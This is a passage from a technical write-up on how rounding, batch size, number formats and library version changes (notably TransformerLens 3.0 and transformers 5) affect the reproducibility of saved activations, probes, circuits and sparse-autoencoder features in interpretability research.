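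Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also report that the smallest change shrinks from fp16 to fp32 by exactly the factor that 13 extra bits predict, 2¹³ = 8,192. But the smallest change mainly reflects the spacing of the format. The standard deviation fell by a factor of about 870, which is still a large improvement but less than the number of bits suggests. In fp32 the steps between representable values are so fine that errors from many additions build up over several steps instead of disappearing.

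The evidence on batch size is mixed. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found more with larger batches when they repeated prompts 50 times alongside different other prompts. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no trend between batch sizes of 2 and 64. The three studies measure different things, and none supports treating a particular batch size as safe. Recording the batch size and keeping it the same is more useful.

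Fu and colleagues used bf16 on three NVIDIA GPUs and one from Huawei and found similar variation on all four. The variation was also similar across versions of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, so a small model isn't necessarily more stable. Token probabilities varied most between 0.1 and 0.9 and hardly at all near 0 or 1, but the logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities. A circuit study that reports logit differences can therefore show the variation even when the model is almost certain of its answer.

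### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to turn on deterministic settings. PyTorch, a library for running models, has a setting that selects deterministic kernels where they exist and can stop with an error where they don't. According to Thinking Machines, avoiding atomic additions barely reduces performance for most operations. The setting doesn't make results match across batch sizes or GPU models, and Yuan and colleagues note that runs can still differ with it on.

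Deterministic settings matter more for methods that use gradients, such as attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. These methods need a backward pass, which in FlashAttention, a common attention kernel, uses atomic additions, whose order can vary between runs. Thinking Machines reports that a widely used version without atomic additions needs 40% more arithmetic.

Another option is to keep the shapes fixed. BlockLock, a method from Qi and colleagues, gives a protected prompt the same padded length and batch size every time, whatever the other prompts are. When the other prompts changed, 52.6% of generated texts matched with ordinary batching and 100% matched with BlockLock. One version of the method added less than 1% to the running time. The guarantee holds only for one combination of hardware, software and batch size.

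Cankaya's results suggest that a checker with the same GPU model and the full configuration can usually expect an exact match without special kernels. This makes regeneration a stricter test, because any difference needs an explanation. For checkers without the right GPU, Cankaya wrote a program that imitates several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor and confirmed it on a full pass through Qwen 3 4B. The program has to add numbers in the same order as each kernel, so it also needs the full configuration of the original run.

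Higher precision makes the differences smaller but doesn't fix the order of operations. Yuan and colleagues estimate that fp32 doubles memory use and running time compared with bf16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in bf16 and converts them to fp32 for each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full fp32. Cooper and colleagues tested LayerCast's matrix products on seven shapes and found that none gave identical bits across the A100, L40S and H100. On the A100 and H100, adding a single row to the batch changed the bits of the first row. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* reports identical fp32 activations, however, so whether fp32 gives an exact match seems to depend on the kernels and shapes.

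Numerical precision can also differ between runs without causing an error message. Modern NVIDIA GPUs often compute nominal fp32 products in TF32, a format that rounds the inputs to 10 fraction bits. Researchers have to turn this off, and Cooper and colleagues warn that PyTorch's switch doesn't affect kernels written in Triton, a separate programming language for GPUs. If the original activations came from a bf16 run, regenerating them in fp32 will not reproduce the saved values exactly.

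Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order for every batch size. When Thinking Machines used them, all 1,000 of its model's answers about Feynman were identical. The matrix products were about 20% slower. In a test with 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B, the total time rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with a better attention kernel. Thinking Machines had not optimised the kernels much, and Cankaya cites a DeepSeek report of much lower overhead for its own versions. Even with these kernels, results can still differ between GPU models or software versions.

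ReproFuse, a method by Cooper and colleagues, is designed to produce the same results on different GPU models. It fixes the order of addition according to the shape of the matrices, avoids tensor cores, and uses only basic fp32 operations that follow a common standard on every GPU. It also turns off autotuning, in which software times several kernels and keeps the fastest, because the fastest kernel can differ between machines. In the seven test cases, the outputs of the linear layers (which multiply by a weight matrix) were identical to the last bit on the A100, L40S and H100. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast.

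Cooper and colleagues then compared complete answers from three models on four benchmarks. In ordinary bf16, the answer text differed between at least two GPUs on between 31% and 100% of problems. LayerCast reduced this to at most 0.51%. With ReproFuse, the text differed on only one problem across all 12 model-benchmark pairings, and the final answer to that problem was still the same. They traced the difference to the attention kernel in the first layer on the H100.

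ReproFuse does not fix the order of operations in attention, normalisation or token selection, and Cooper and colleagues tested it only on single NVIDIA GPUs. Matching text also does not guarantee matching numbers. The gap between the top two logits was identical to the last bit on the A100 and L40S at 98.4% of positions, but the H100 matched either of them at only 9.6%. Where the gaps differed, the median difference was 0.000008. An activation file regenerated on an H100 should therefore closely match one from an A100, but the two files will probably have different content hashes.

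## When rounding differences change an interpretability result

The third condition for relying on a saved file is that the finding does not depend on differences as small as those between two runs. Whether a finding meets this condition depends on its margin, the distance between the measured value and the threshold at which the conclusion would change. If a probe's cutoff is zero and a new run shifts its scores by 0.01, an example that scored 2.0 keeps its label, but the label of one that scored 0.004 may change. Conclusions drawn from the same file can therefore have very different margins.

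Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared texts run alone and in batches, and found that 99.9% of the changes in the gap between the two highest logits were no larger than six steps of the number format, about 0.375 in bf16 and 0.047 in fp16. Such changes would almost never displace a top token that leads by a whole logit, but in bf16 they could displace one that leads by 0.05.

### How often a probe's verdict changes

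In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Alizishaan Khatri tested whether rounding changes probes' outputs. Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with batches of 4, 8 and 16, in fp32, bf16 and fp16, and saved activations from four depths and four token positions: the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. Khatri then trained 768 probes to label film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Each probe was trained on activations from one configuration and then applied to activations from the others.

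The most informative test applied the same probe to activations from two runs and counted the examples that the probe classified differently. The runs differed in batch size, number format or both.

| Token the probe reads | Verdicts that changed | Where the generated text matched | Where it differed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
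| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

At the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. Both runs had the same tokens there, so only rounding could change a verdict. By the 20th generated token the rate was 2.76%, but most of the changes came from examples where the two runs had generated different text.

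Even where the text matched, verdicts changed about twice as often as at the prompt. One likely reason is that the probes were less accurate on later tokens, so more examples lay close to the probes' decision boundary. Khatri also compared the two texts at only four positions, so some texts that counted as matching may have differed between those positions.

In fp32, changing only the batch size changed none of the 201,960 verdicts. Part of this result was inevitable, because nearly all of Llama's and Qwen's prompt activations were identical to the last bit. The stronger evidence comes from Gemma and from the generated tokens, where the activations did differ, typically by less than one part in a million.

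In bf16, changing the batch size moved the prompt activations by about 0.5% to 1.3%, depending on the model. This changed 0.14% of the probes' classifications but 2.1% of the models' next-token choices. The probe separates two classes that are usually far apart, while the model selects from more than 100,000 tokens, and the top two are often nearly tied.

Someone who regenerates activations and compares only the accuracies can miss most of these changes, because accuracy measures how many verdicts are right, regardless of which ones. Suppose a probe is right on 900 of 1,000 messages in the first run. In the second, 15 of those verdicts become wrong and 13 of the wrong ones become right. Accuracy falls only from 90.0% to 89.8%, although 28 verdicts changed. In Khatri's data for the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts switched in one direction and 6,813 in the other. These changes matter if the finding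 is about individual cases, such as which transcripts a deception probe flags.

Khatri distinguishes three outcomes of a numerical difference:

- It is harmless if it changes the activations but no decision.
- It affects the model's behaviour if it changes a generated token.
- The number format itself can fail. Values above 65,504 don't fit in fp16, and Gemma-3-4B's activations exceed this limit. From the middle of the model onwards, every activation Khatri recorded in fp16 was invalid, and so was every logit.

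Khatri left the invalid runs out of the results. A checker can find such runs by searching a file for invalid values before analysing it.

The study used batches of 4 to 16, which are small for an online service, and larger batches may use other kernels. Both tasks were easy, with some spam probes above 99% accuracy. Probes for deception or misuse face harder cases and often have to keep false alarms rare, so their margins may be smaller. The fp32 versions of Llama and Qwen also needed a different GPU from the other runs, so for these models, differences between fp32 and the other formats could come from the format, the GPU, or both. Khatri trained each probe only once, so the study can't compare the changes it measured with the effect of a new training seed.

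### Replaying saved text

A researcher who lets a model write new answers and compares the activations at the 20th token may be comparing activations on different words. Two separate checks avoid this confusion:

1. Feed the saved prompt and the saved answer back into the model, and compare the new activations with the saved ones. If the model and code are right, any differences come from rounding.
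2. Let the model write new answers to the saved prompts, and count how many differ from the saved answers. This measures how much the text itself varies between runs.

The first check requires the exact tokens of the answer. If the file contains only activations, a checker can't tell a rounding difference from a change in the text.

Even with the right tokens, a replay doesn't repeat the original computation exactly. While a model generates text, it stores vectors called keys and values for every earlier token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Generation fills this cache one token at a time, whereas a replay usually computes all the entries in one pass.

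*Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) compares the two methods on 200 questions from GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The researchers gave the model identical opening tokens and built the KV cache with each method. In bf16, the two caches differed by a median of 1.2%, and the model continued with different text on 166 of the 200 questions. In fp32, the difference was about 0.0004% and no continuation changed. The bf16 scores again reflected little of the variation. The model got 93 questions right with one method and 95 with the other, but 20 answers switched between right and wrong.

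*The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) studies a similar difference between fp16 runs with and without a KV cache. Copying the residual stream from one run into the other at every layer did not bring the outputs closer together, and the researchers concluded that the rounding errors persist in the stored keys and values. A file that holds only the residual stream may therefore lack the information needed to explain why a model produced a particular continuation.

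Checkers can allow for rounding differences by setting a tolerance. *TOPLOC* (2025), a method for verifying an outside provider's output, replays the generated text in one pass and compares the final activations. The researchers measured typical errors, then set separate limits for bf16 and fp32. Someone checking a saved activation file could likewise measure how much activations usually differ between generation and replay, then see whether the saved file differs from its replay by no more than that.

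### An estimate for circuits

No published study appears to have changed only the batch size or the GPU and then recomputed a circuit. We can still estimate the size of the effect from the margin.

Suppose a circuit consists of every edge (a connection between two components) whose score passes a threshold. A new run shifts each score slightly. An edge enters or leaves the circuit only if its score was closer to the threshold than the size of the shift, and the shift went in the right direction. The expected number of edges that change sides is therefore

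edges that change sides ≈ ρ × δ

where ρ is the density of scores at the threshold (the number of edges per unit of score) and δ is the average size of the shift.

For example, suppose 300 edges pass the threshold and 100 edges have scores within 10% of it on either side, which is 5 edges for each 1% of the threshold. If the scores shift by 1% on average, about 5 edges cross the threshold. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one, is then about 0.98.

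The edges that rounding moves across the inclusion threshold are among the weakest in the circuit, so the faithfulness of the whole circuit should barely change. But a claim about one particular edge is less reliable the closer that edge's score is to the threshold.

This estimate assumes that the researcher scores all the edges before applying the threshold. Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), a widely used search method, instead tests edges in sequence and removes each unimportant one before testing the next. If rounding changes one decision, it can also change the scores of later edges, so the final circuits could differ by more than the formula predicts.

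### Small differences between large numbers

The 1% figure is probably too optimistic. A patching score is the difference between two outputs, which are nearly equal when the effect is small. Subtracting them removes most of what they have in common but leaves the rounding errors, a problem known as cancellation.

In bf16, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Suppose patching an edge raises a logit by 0.05:

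- If the logit rises from 20.00 to 20.05, both values round to 20.0 and the effect vanishes.
- If it rises from 20.04 to 20.09, the values round to 20.0 and 20.125, so the measured effect is 0.125, or 2.5 times the true one.

The error in each logit is less than 0.3%, but the error in the score is 100% or more.

Averaging over prompts can remove much of this rounding error. If the logits fall at random points between rounding steps, a true effect of 0.05 shows up as 0.125 on about 40% of prompts and as 0 on the rest, which averages to 0.05. This works only if the errors aren't all in the same direction. Khatri found no consistent direction in the activation changes caused by batch size, which supports that assumption.

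Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's figures let us estimate how many prompts this takes. In bf16, batching changed the gap between two logits by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.084. A patching score subtracts one such gap from another, so if the errors are independent, the error in the score for a single prompt pair has a standard deviation of 0.084 × √2, or about 0.12. Averaging over n pairs divides this by √n. The table applies these figures to the example above, using a threshold of 0.10 and assuming normally distributed errors.

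| Format | Prompt pairs | Average shift, as a share of the threshold | Edges that change sides | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 100 | 9.5% | about 47 | 0.85 |
| bf16 | 10,000 | 0.95% | about 5 | 0.98 |
| fp16 | 100 | 1.2% | about 6 | 0.98 |
| fp32 | 100 | 0.001% | none | 1.00 |

These estimates are rough because the measurements come from a small Qwen model and from the two leading tokens, not from a patching experiment. The clean and patched runs also share all the computation before the patched component, so some of their errors should cancel out, making the real shifts smaller. But the table suggests that a circuit found from 100 prompt pairs in bf16 could differ noticeably between two correct runs, while the same study in fp32 should find the same circuit both times.

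Rounding has an extreme effect on Pythia-70M, a small open language model. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin, 2026) reports that the model's loss on Wikipedia text was 4.55 in fp32 and 6.68 in bf16. The loss is the average negative log probability the model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better. The model's median logit was 1,061, while its two highest logits typically differed by 0.73. Neighbouring bf16 values between 1,024 and 2,048 are 8 apart, so rounding destroys the ranking of the leading tokens.

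The large logits would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. When Salishev and colleagues stored the weights in bf16 but did the arithmetic in fp32, the loss was 4.56, almost the same as with fp32 throughout. So the damage came from rounding during the computation, mostly in the final step that produces the logits. In a patching study of this model in bf16, most small effects would appear as either 0 or 8.

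The order of operations also matters. In a small image model, Salishev and colleagues computed products as differences between much larger squares. When they rounded the sums of squares before subtracting, the error was 57%. Subtracting term by term lowered it to 14%, and rescaling the numbers first reduced it to 2.7%. In a patching study, the comparable precaution is to compute the logits in fp32 and take the difference before any rounding to 16 bits. Converting logits that have already been rounded back to fp32 doesn't restore the lost digits.

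### Circuits found with coarse number formats

The closest experiment on circuits changes the number format rather than the batch size. In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to speed up ACDC by running GPT-2 with fewer bits per number. They tested how well the search recovered the known circuit for indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. Their measure, AUC-ROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the known circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

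Rounding all weights and activations to 8 bits lowered the search's score from 0.98 in fp32 to 0.53. The paper gives two reasons for the drop. The effect of removing one edge is often smaller than the smallest step of the 8-bit format, so it rounds to zero. And when the model adds a small activation to a much larger one in the residual stream, the small one's digits are lost.

Wang, Yang and colleagues then kept only the attention head under test in fp32, with the other heads in 8 bits and the remaining components in bf16, and the score recovered to 0.96. In a separate comparison, using 16 bits instead of 8 raised the score only from 0.93 to 0.96. The precision of the component under test therefore seems to matter much more than the precision of the rest of the model.

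The collapse to 0.53 is weak evidence about ordinary bf16 runs, because the 8-bit format has only 3 fraction bits, which makes its steps 16 times coarser than bf16's. Two searches can also both score 0.96 while selecting somewhat different edges, because AUC-ROC, like accuracy, is a summary.

Researchers could test this directly on a small model by scoring the edges at two batch sizes in the same number format, then reporting how many edges appear in only one of the two resulting circuits and the circuits' Jaccard index. The test would take little compute, since the full fp32 search on GPT-2 took Wang, Yang and colleagues 99 minutes. Publishing the score of every edge would also let readers count how many lie close to the threshold, which they can't do from a list of the selected edges.

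### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoder features are much more sensitive to rounding if the checker retrains the autoencoder instead of reusing the existing one. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) saved activations from GPT-2 small for 20 million tokens and made slightly altered copies of the file. Yeung first applied an existing autoencoder to each copy and measured how closely its feature values matched the originals, then trained a new autoencoder on each copy with the same seed and data order. A feature counted as kept if its activations had a correlation above 0.9 with those of a feature in the new autoencoder.

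| Change to the activations | Average correlation, existing autoencoder | Features kept after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% |
| One value moved by the smallest fp32 step | above 0.999999 | 99.98% |
| One value in a million moved by that step | above 0.999999 | 70.5% |
| All values rounded to fp16 | 0.99997 | 60.6% |
| Model run in bf16 | 0.998 | 51.2% |
| None, but a new training seed | not applicable | 23.0% |

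With the existing autoencoder, all these changes had almost no visible effect. After retraining, even tiny changes affected a large share of the features, and the size of the change made surprisingly little difference. Training takes thousands of steps, each building on the last, so a small early difference can lead to a different set of features. Most of the lost features had shifted rather than disappeared. Lowering the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.7 raised the share kept after the one-in-a-million change from 70.5% to 89.8%.

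A researcher who regenerates activations in another configuration and trains a new autoencoder should therefore expect many features to differ, even if nothing is wrong. The new autoencoder should be compared with ones trained on the original file with new seeds. Yeung found that 774 of 4,860 active features appeared with all three seeds. Of those 774, 95.7% survived retraining after rounding to fp16. A finding about one of these features is much safer than one about a feature that appeared with only one seed.

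The percentages depend on the amount of training. With ten times as much training, the share of features that still appeared with a new seed rose from 23.0% to 42.3%. Yeung also used only two models, and the detailed results apply to one type of autoencoder.

Retraining doesn't always amplify rounding differences. When Yeung trained linear probes on the fp16 copy, their accuracy on film reviews changed by one example and the learned directions were practically the same. A more drastic compression, which kept only 256 dimensions of each activation, reduced accuracy on the reviews by half a point but changed the probe's direction substantially (a cosine similarity of 0.50, where 1 means identical). Two probes with similar accuracy may therefore have found different directions in the model.

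Developers round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and this is a larger change than any difference between ordinary runs. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) measured the effect on Gemma-2-2B with an existing autoencoder. At 8 bits, 99.1% of the active features still correlated above 0.9 with their original values, but at 6 bits only 51.3% did. At 7 bits, 18.7% of the features fell below 0.9, even though the model's text predictions improved slightly on one standard measure.

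Weak features were the least likely to survive. At 6 bits, only 5% of the features in the quarter with the lowest peak activations survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Duan concludes that a compressed model's good performance is not enough to show that findings from the full-precision model also hold for it. Saved activations from the original model are therefore weak evidence about what a deployed 6-bit version computes.

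## How library versions change what a saved activation means

The fourth condition for relying on a saved file is that current code interprets its contents the same way as the code that saved it. A software update can break this condition by changing the calculation that uses the file, even if the file itself stays the same.

TransformerLens made a change of this kind in version 3.0, released in April 2026. Until then, its standard loading function rewrote a model's weights to make them easier to interpret. The new loader, `TransformerBridge`, keeps the weights as they come from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains the widely used transformers library for running them. The TransformerLens migration guide calls this "the biggest behavioral change". Researchers who want the old processing now have to add a line of code (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*).

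The release also renamed the places where users can read activations. `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` became `blocks.0.hook_in`, though the old name still works. Larson may remove the old names in version 4.0, and scripts that use them would then stop with an error. The changed default is harder to notice because an old script with an updated loading call runs normally but saves different numbers under the same names.

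### Folding and centring in two dimensions

GPT-2 applies LayerNorm to the residual stream before passing it to each attention layer or MLP. TransformerLens' *Further comments* breaks LayerNorm into four steps: subtract the vector's mean, divide the result by its root mean square, multiply each number by a learned weight, and add a learned bias.

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, (5, 1). The LayerNorm weights are (3, 0.5) and the biases are zero. A neuron in the next layer has weights (2, 4).

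1. Subtracting the mean, 3, gives (2, −2).
2. Dividing by the root mean square, 2, gives (1, −1).
3. Multiplying by the LayerNorm weights gives (3, −0.5).
4. The neuron computes 3 × 2 + (−0.5) × 4 = 4.

Folding multiplies the LayerNorm weights into the neuron's weights, which become (3 × 2, 0.5 × 4) = (6, 2), and removes step 3. The neuron now computes 1 × 6 + (−1) × 2, which is still 4. TransformerLens then subtracts the mean of the new weights, leaving (2, −2). This doesn't change the output, because the normalised vector always sums to zero. But the neuron's input has changed from (3, −0.5) to (1, −1).

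Centring changes the weights that write to the residual stream. Suppose the stream holds (5, 1), the sum of (4, 2) from an attention layer and (1, −1) from an MLP. Centring subtracts the mean from each contribution, so both become (1, −1) and the stream holds (2, −2). Later layers still compute the same thing, because LayerNorm would have subtracted the mean anyway. But the attention layer's contribution, which was about three times as long as the MLP's, is now the same length. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends centred weights for studies of vector lengths in the residual stream.

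The old default also centred the logits. If a model with a two-token vocabulary produces logits of 7 and 4, centring turns them into 1.5 and −1.5. The difference is still 3, so the probabilities are the same.

The last piece of processing concerns a constant that each attention head in GPT-2 adds to its output, whatever the prompt. The old default moved these constants into a single bias for the whole layer. The layer's total output is the same, but each head's output loses its constant. For a model like GPT-2, the old and new defaults therefore compare as follows, apart from rounding:

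| Saved quantity | Old default, compared with raw weights |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | Each vector has its mean subtracted |
| Normalised vector that a layer reads | Lacks the LayerNorm weights and biases |
| Output of one head | Lacks the head's constant and has its mean subtracted |
| Logits | All shifted by the same amount at a given position |
| Attention patterns and MLP neuron values | Same |
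| Logit differences and probabilities | Same |

A patching study that measures logit differences should get the same scores with either default, as long as all its activations come from the same one. Mean ablation also gives the same result, because the average includes the head's constant whenever the head's output does. Zero ablation gives different results, because setting a head to zero removes its constant with raw weights but leaves it in the layer's bias with the old default.

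Centring is only valid for models that subtract the mean during normalisation. Llama and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. RMSNorm turns (5, 1) into about (1.39, 0.28) but turns the centred version, (2, −2), into (1, −1), so centring would change the model's predictions. The TransformerLens reference page for the old loader, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, specifies that centring should be off for these models. Folding alone leaves the residual stream unchanged, because it only affects the layers that read from the stream.

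### Old files under the new default

The simplest error is combining an old activation with new weights. Suppose a researcher saved the normalised vector (1, −1) under the old default and now patches it into a model with raw weights. The neuron computes 1 × 2 + (−1) × 4 = −2 instead of 4. The file is intact, and the code raises no error.

Direct logit attribution can fail in the same way. This method estimates how much each component contributes to a logit by multiplying the component's output by the weights that produce the logits. The logit lens multiplies the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer by the same weights. Code written for the old default assumes these weights already include the final LayerNorm weights. When the code is run with raw weights, the LayerNorm weights are left out, and TransformerLens warns that the result is "different (wrong) attributions". The raw weights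 are correct, so a researcher can also fix the analysis by applying the LayerNorm weights explicitly.

The effect on a probe depends on which activations it was trained on. If each number in the raw activation equals the corresponding centred number plus m, a linear probe's score changes by m times the sum of its weights. For example, a probe that outputs "yes" whenever the second number is negative outputs "yes" for the centred vector (2, −2) and "no" for the raw vector (5, 1), although both represent the same state of the model.

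Many old probes should be safe from this problem. If each training vector has a mean of zero and the training includes the usual penalty on squared weights, the probe's weights also sum to zero, so adding m to every dimension has no effect on its output. This no longer holds if the researcher rescaled each dimension separately before training. Nor does it protect a probe that was trained on raw activations and is tested on an old centred file.

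Steering means adding a direction to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. In a model with LayerNorm, the direction's mean is subtracted, so an old direction added at its original size has the same effect with raw weights. But researchers often scale directions to a length of 1 first. If the raw direction is (5, 1), the scaled vector has a length of only 0.55 after LayerNorm subtracts its mean. The centred version, (2, −2), keeps its full length of 1. At the same steering strength, the raw direction therefore has a little over half the effect of the centred one.

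These examples exaggerate the problem because their vectors have only two dimensions, and the mean is one of them. In GPT-2 small the mean is one of 768 dimensions, and its importance depends on how large it is compared with the rest of the vector. A checker can test whether a file came from centred weights by averaging the 768 numbers in each saved residual stream vector. If every average is zero apart from rounding, it almost certainly did. Subtracting each vector's mean converts a raw file to a centred one, but reversing this requires running the model, because the centred file no longer contains the means.

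The old default was riskier for sparse autoencoders. The *Usage Guide* for SAELens, a library for training and running these autoencoders, warns that the old processing "may break your SAE", because most autoencoders were trained on raw activations. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* also says it is often best to turn centring off when generating training data. Version 3.0 therefore makes it easier to use most saved autoencoders correctly, but it breaks old scripts for logit attribution.

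### Compatibility mode

To get the old processing in version 3.0, a researcher loads the model and then calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which changes the model's weights in place. TransformerLens warns against calling it twice because the second call repeats the centring subtractions. Getting the raw weights back requires reloading the model.

This mistake is easy to make in a notebook, where researchers run blocks of code in any order. Rerunning the same block repeats the call. Activations saved before the call are raw and those saved after it are processed, even though both come from the same model object in the same session.

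The function also has a `no_processing` option, which makes the old names available but leaves the weights unchanged. A file with old-style names could therefore contain activations from processed or unprocessed weights. A record that compatibility mode was on isn't enough to tell which, unless it also includes this option and the separate switches for folding and centring.

### Reimplementing a model or wrapping the original

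TransformerLens changed its default as part of a larger redesign. Earlier versions contained their own implementation of every supported model. This gave all models the same component names and structure, but someone had to adapt each new architecture by hand. Larson also describes any departure from the Hugging Face version as "a latent source of bugs".

The library's release history includes several such departures. Safety's *Transformer-lens*, a security company's copy of the release notes, lists changes in version 2.2.0 that made the GPT-2 and MLP code match Hugging Face exactly. The developers urged everyone to update immediately because the changes improved accuracy. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.3.1 changed the attention scale for Gemma 2, and version 2.8.1 corrected how Llama 3.1 represents token positions. Activations saved before such a fix can differ from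 the original model's by more than rounding, and rerunning the old version would reproduce the error.

Version 3.0 instead wraps the Hugging Face model and attaches its reading points to it. Larson reports that this version supports 48 architectures and comes with tests that compare its outputs with the original's. The disadvantage is that the wrapped code can change too. Dumas (2025) describes this tradeoff in *nnterp*, which presents a library that gives wrapped models a common set of names.

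Dumas's example is transformers 4.54. Before that version, each layer of a Llama or Qwen model returned a tuple whose first item held the activations, and many scripts used `output[0]` to get them. From 4.54 on, the layer returned the activations directly. For a batch of 8 prompts with 15 tokens each, the same code then returned the activations for only the first prompt instead of all 8. A script that then averaged over everything except the vector's own dimensions would still produce a vector of the right length. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

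nnterp runs a set of tests when it loads a model. They check that activations have the expected shapes, that attention probabilities sum to 1, and that editing an activation changes the output. The tests caught the 4.54 problem on the day of the release. Dumas describes them as sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs, and they would not detect a difference in centring, since a centred vector has the right shape and affects the output normally.

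Reimplementations can also agree very closely with the originals. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, extracted 21 emotion vectors from Llama 3.2 3B, once through TransformerLens and once directly from the Hugging Face model. The average cosine similarity between matching vectors was 0.999998. Hugging Face puts the embeddings at index 0, so Jeong had to match `blocks.11.hook_resid_post` in TransformerLens with `hidden_states[12]` in Hugging Face. Using 11 for both would have compared neighbouring layers.

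Jeong's result is good evidence for one layer of one Llama model, but it doesn't extend to GPT-2. Llama uses RMSNorm, so centring shouldn't apply to it, and folding doesn't affect the residual stream that Jeong measured. The same comparison on GPT-2 under the old default would have included the effect of centring.

### Number formats, tokens and attention

Because TransformerLens 3.0 runs Hugging Face's code, a file made with it depends on the versions of both TransformerLens and transformers. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes* state that transformers moved from a minor release every five weeks to one every week. By November 2026 it had reached version 5.22.2 (Releasebot, *Hugging Face Release Notes*, 2026). *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (2026), a replication study, reports small output differences between versions 4 and 5 and attributes them to internal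 changes. PyTorch does the underlying arithmetic, and its *Numerical accuracy* notes state that bitwise identical results are not guaranteed across PyTorch releases.

Version 5 also changed the default number format. Previously, transformers converted a model to fp32 unless the user chose another format, but now it keeps the format the developers saved the model in. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the loader takes the format from the model's configuration file or, if it isn't there, from the first suitable weight it finds. For a model saved in bf16, an old script that doesn't specify a format used to produce fp32 activations and now produces bf16 ones, which are rounded much more coarsely.

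Defaults can also change the input. When a user passes text to the old TransformerLens loader, it normally adds a start token, even for models that weren't trained with one. It does this because attention heads often attend to the first position when no other token is relevant, and lose information about whatever token is there. The default is off for some models, such as Bloom. Leaving out the start token shifts every position by one and changes the activations, because later tokens can no longer attend to it. The setting has no effect if the user supplies token numbers instead of text, so saving the token numbers avoids the problem.

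The function that formats conversations for chat models used to return a list of tokens by default, but in transformers 5 it returns a dictionary containing the tokens and a mask. A script that uses the result's length to find where the model's answer starts would now get 2, the number of entries in the dictionary.

Faster attention implementations such as FlashAttention don't make attention patterns available, so Dumas's library has to switch to a slower one, eager attention, to save them. Activations saved along with attention patterns may therefore come from a different implementation than activations saved without them. The implementation can also affect methods that use gradients. Bergson's *Numerical Stability*, the documentation of a library that computes gradients for individual examples, reports that optimised attention can give inconsistent results when examples share a batch. It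 provides a test that finds which settings a given model needs.

### Telling a bug from rounding

When a saved activation and a new one disagree slightly, the size of the difference doesn't reveal the cause. A wrong setting can produce a difference as small as accumulated rounding. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* describes a procedure for comparing the library's version of a model with the Hugging Face original:

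1. Load both in fp32 with eager attention, and turn off weight processing. Start with a single token, then try 5 to 10, then longer inputs.
2. Compare the embeddings, then the residual stream after each layer, and find the first point where the two disagree. The fault is between that point and the previous one.
3. Run both versions again in fp64, a 64-bit format with 52 fraction bits. If the difference shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude, it was rounding. If it stays about the same size, it is a bug.

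The test works because fp64 has 29 more fraction bits than fp32, so its steps are about 540 million (2²⁹) times finer. A rounding difference of 0.00003 should shrink to less than a billionth, while a wrong scale factor or a missing constant has the same effect in any format. The test requires every step to run in fp64, because converting to fp32 partway through leaves a rounding error that looks like a bug.

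If the two versions match without weight processing but differ with it, TransformerLens recommends turning on folding and each kind of centring separately to see which one introduces the difference. This comparison needs a quantity that processing should not change, such as the logit difference. GPT-2's residual stream is unsuitable because processing is supposed to change it.

Someone who has only an old file can't rerun it in fp64, but they can regenerate the activations with the old and new library versions, see which result matches the file, and use the fp64 test on any difference between the versions.

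TransformerLens also publishes the largest absolute differences it normally sees between its wrapped models and the originals in a single run:

| Format and attention | Normal difference |
|---|---|
| fp32, eager | below 0.00005 |
| fp32, PyTorch's optimised attention | below 0.0005 |
| bf16, eager | below 0.01 |

In fp32 with eager attention, it treats any difference of 0.0001 or more as suspicious. These limits come from experience with one library and don't change with the size of the numbers. Between 2 and 4, neighbouring bf16 values are already 0.016 apart, so two bf16 activations in that range either match exactly or exceed the limit. The same can happen in fp32. Pythia-70M has a median logit of 1,061, and neighbouring fp32 values at that size are about 0.00012 apart, so a difference of one rounding step counts as suspicious. A limit that scales with the size of the activations is better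 for checking a saved file.

Mixture-of-experts models need extra care. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains several MLPs, called experts, and a router scores them for each token and uses only the highest-scoring ones. If two experts are nearly tied for the last available slot, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model uses, sending the token through different weights. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that for Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, the logit errors in half precision had a standard deviation of about 0.002 compared with the original model.

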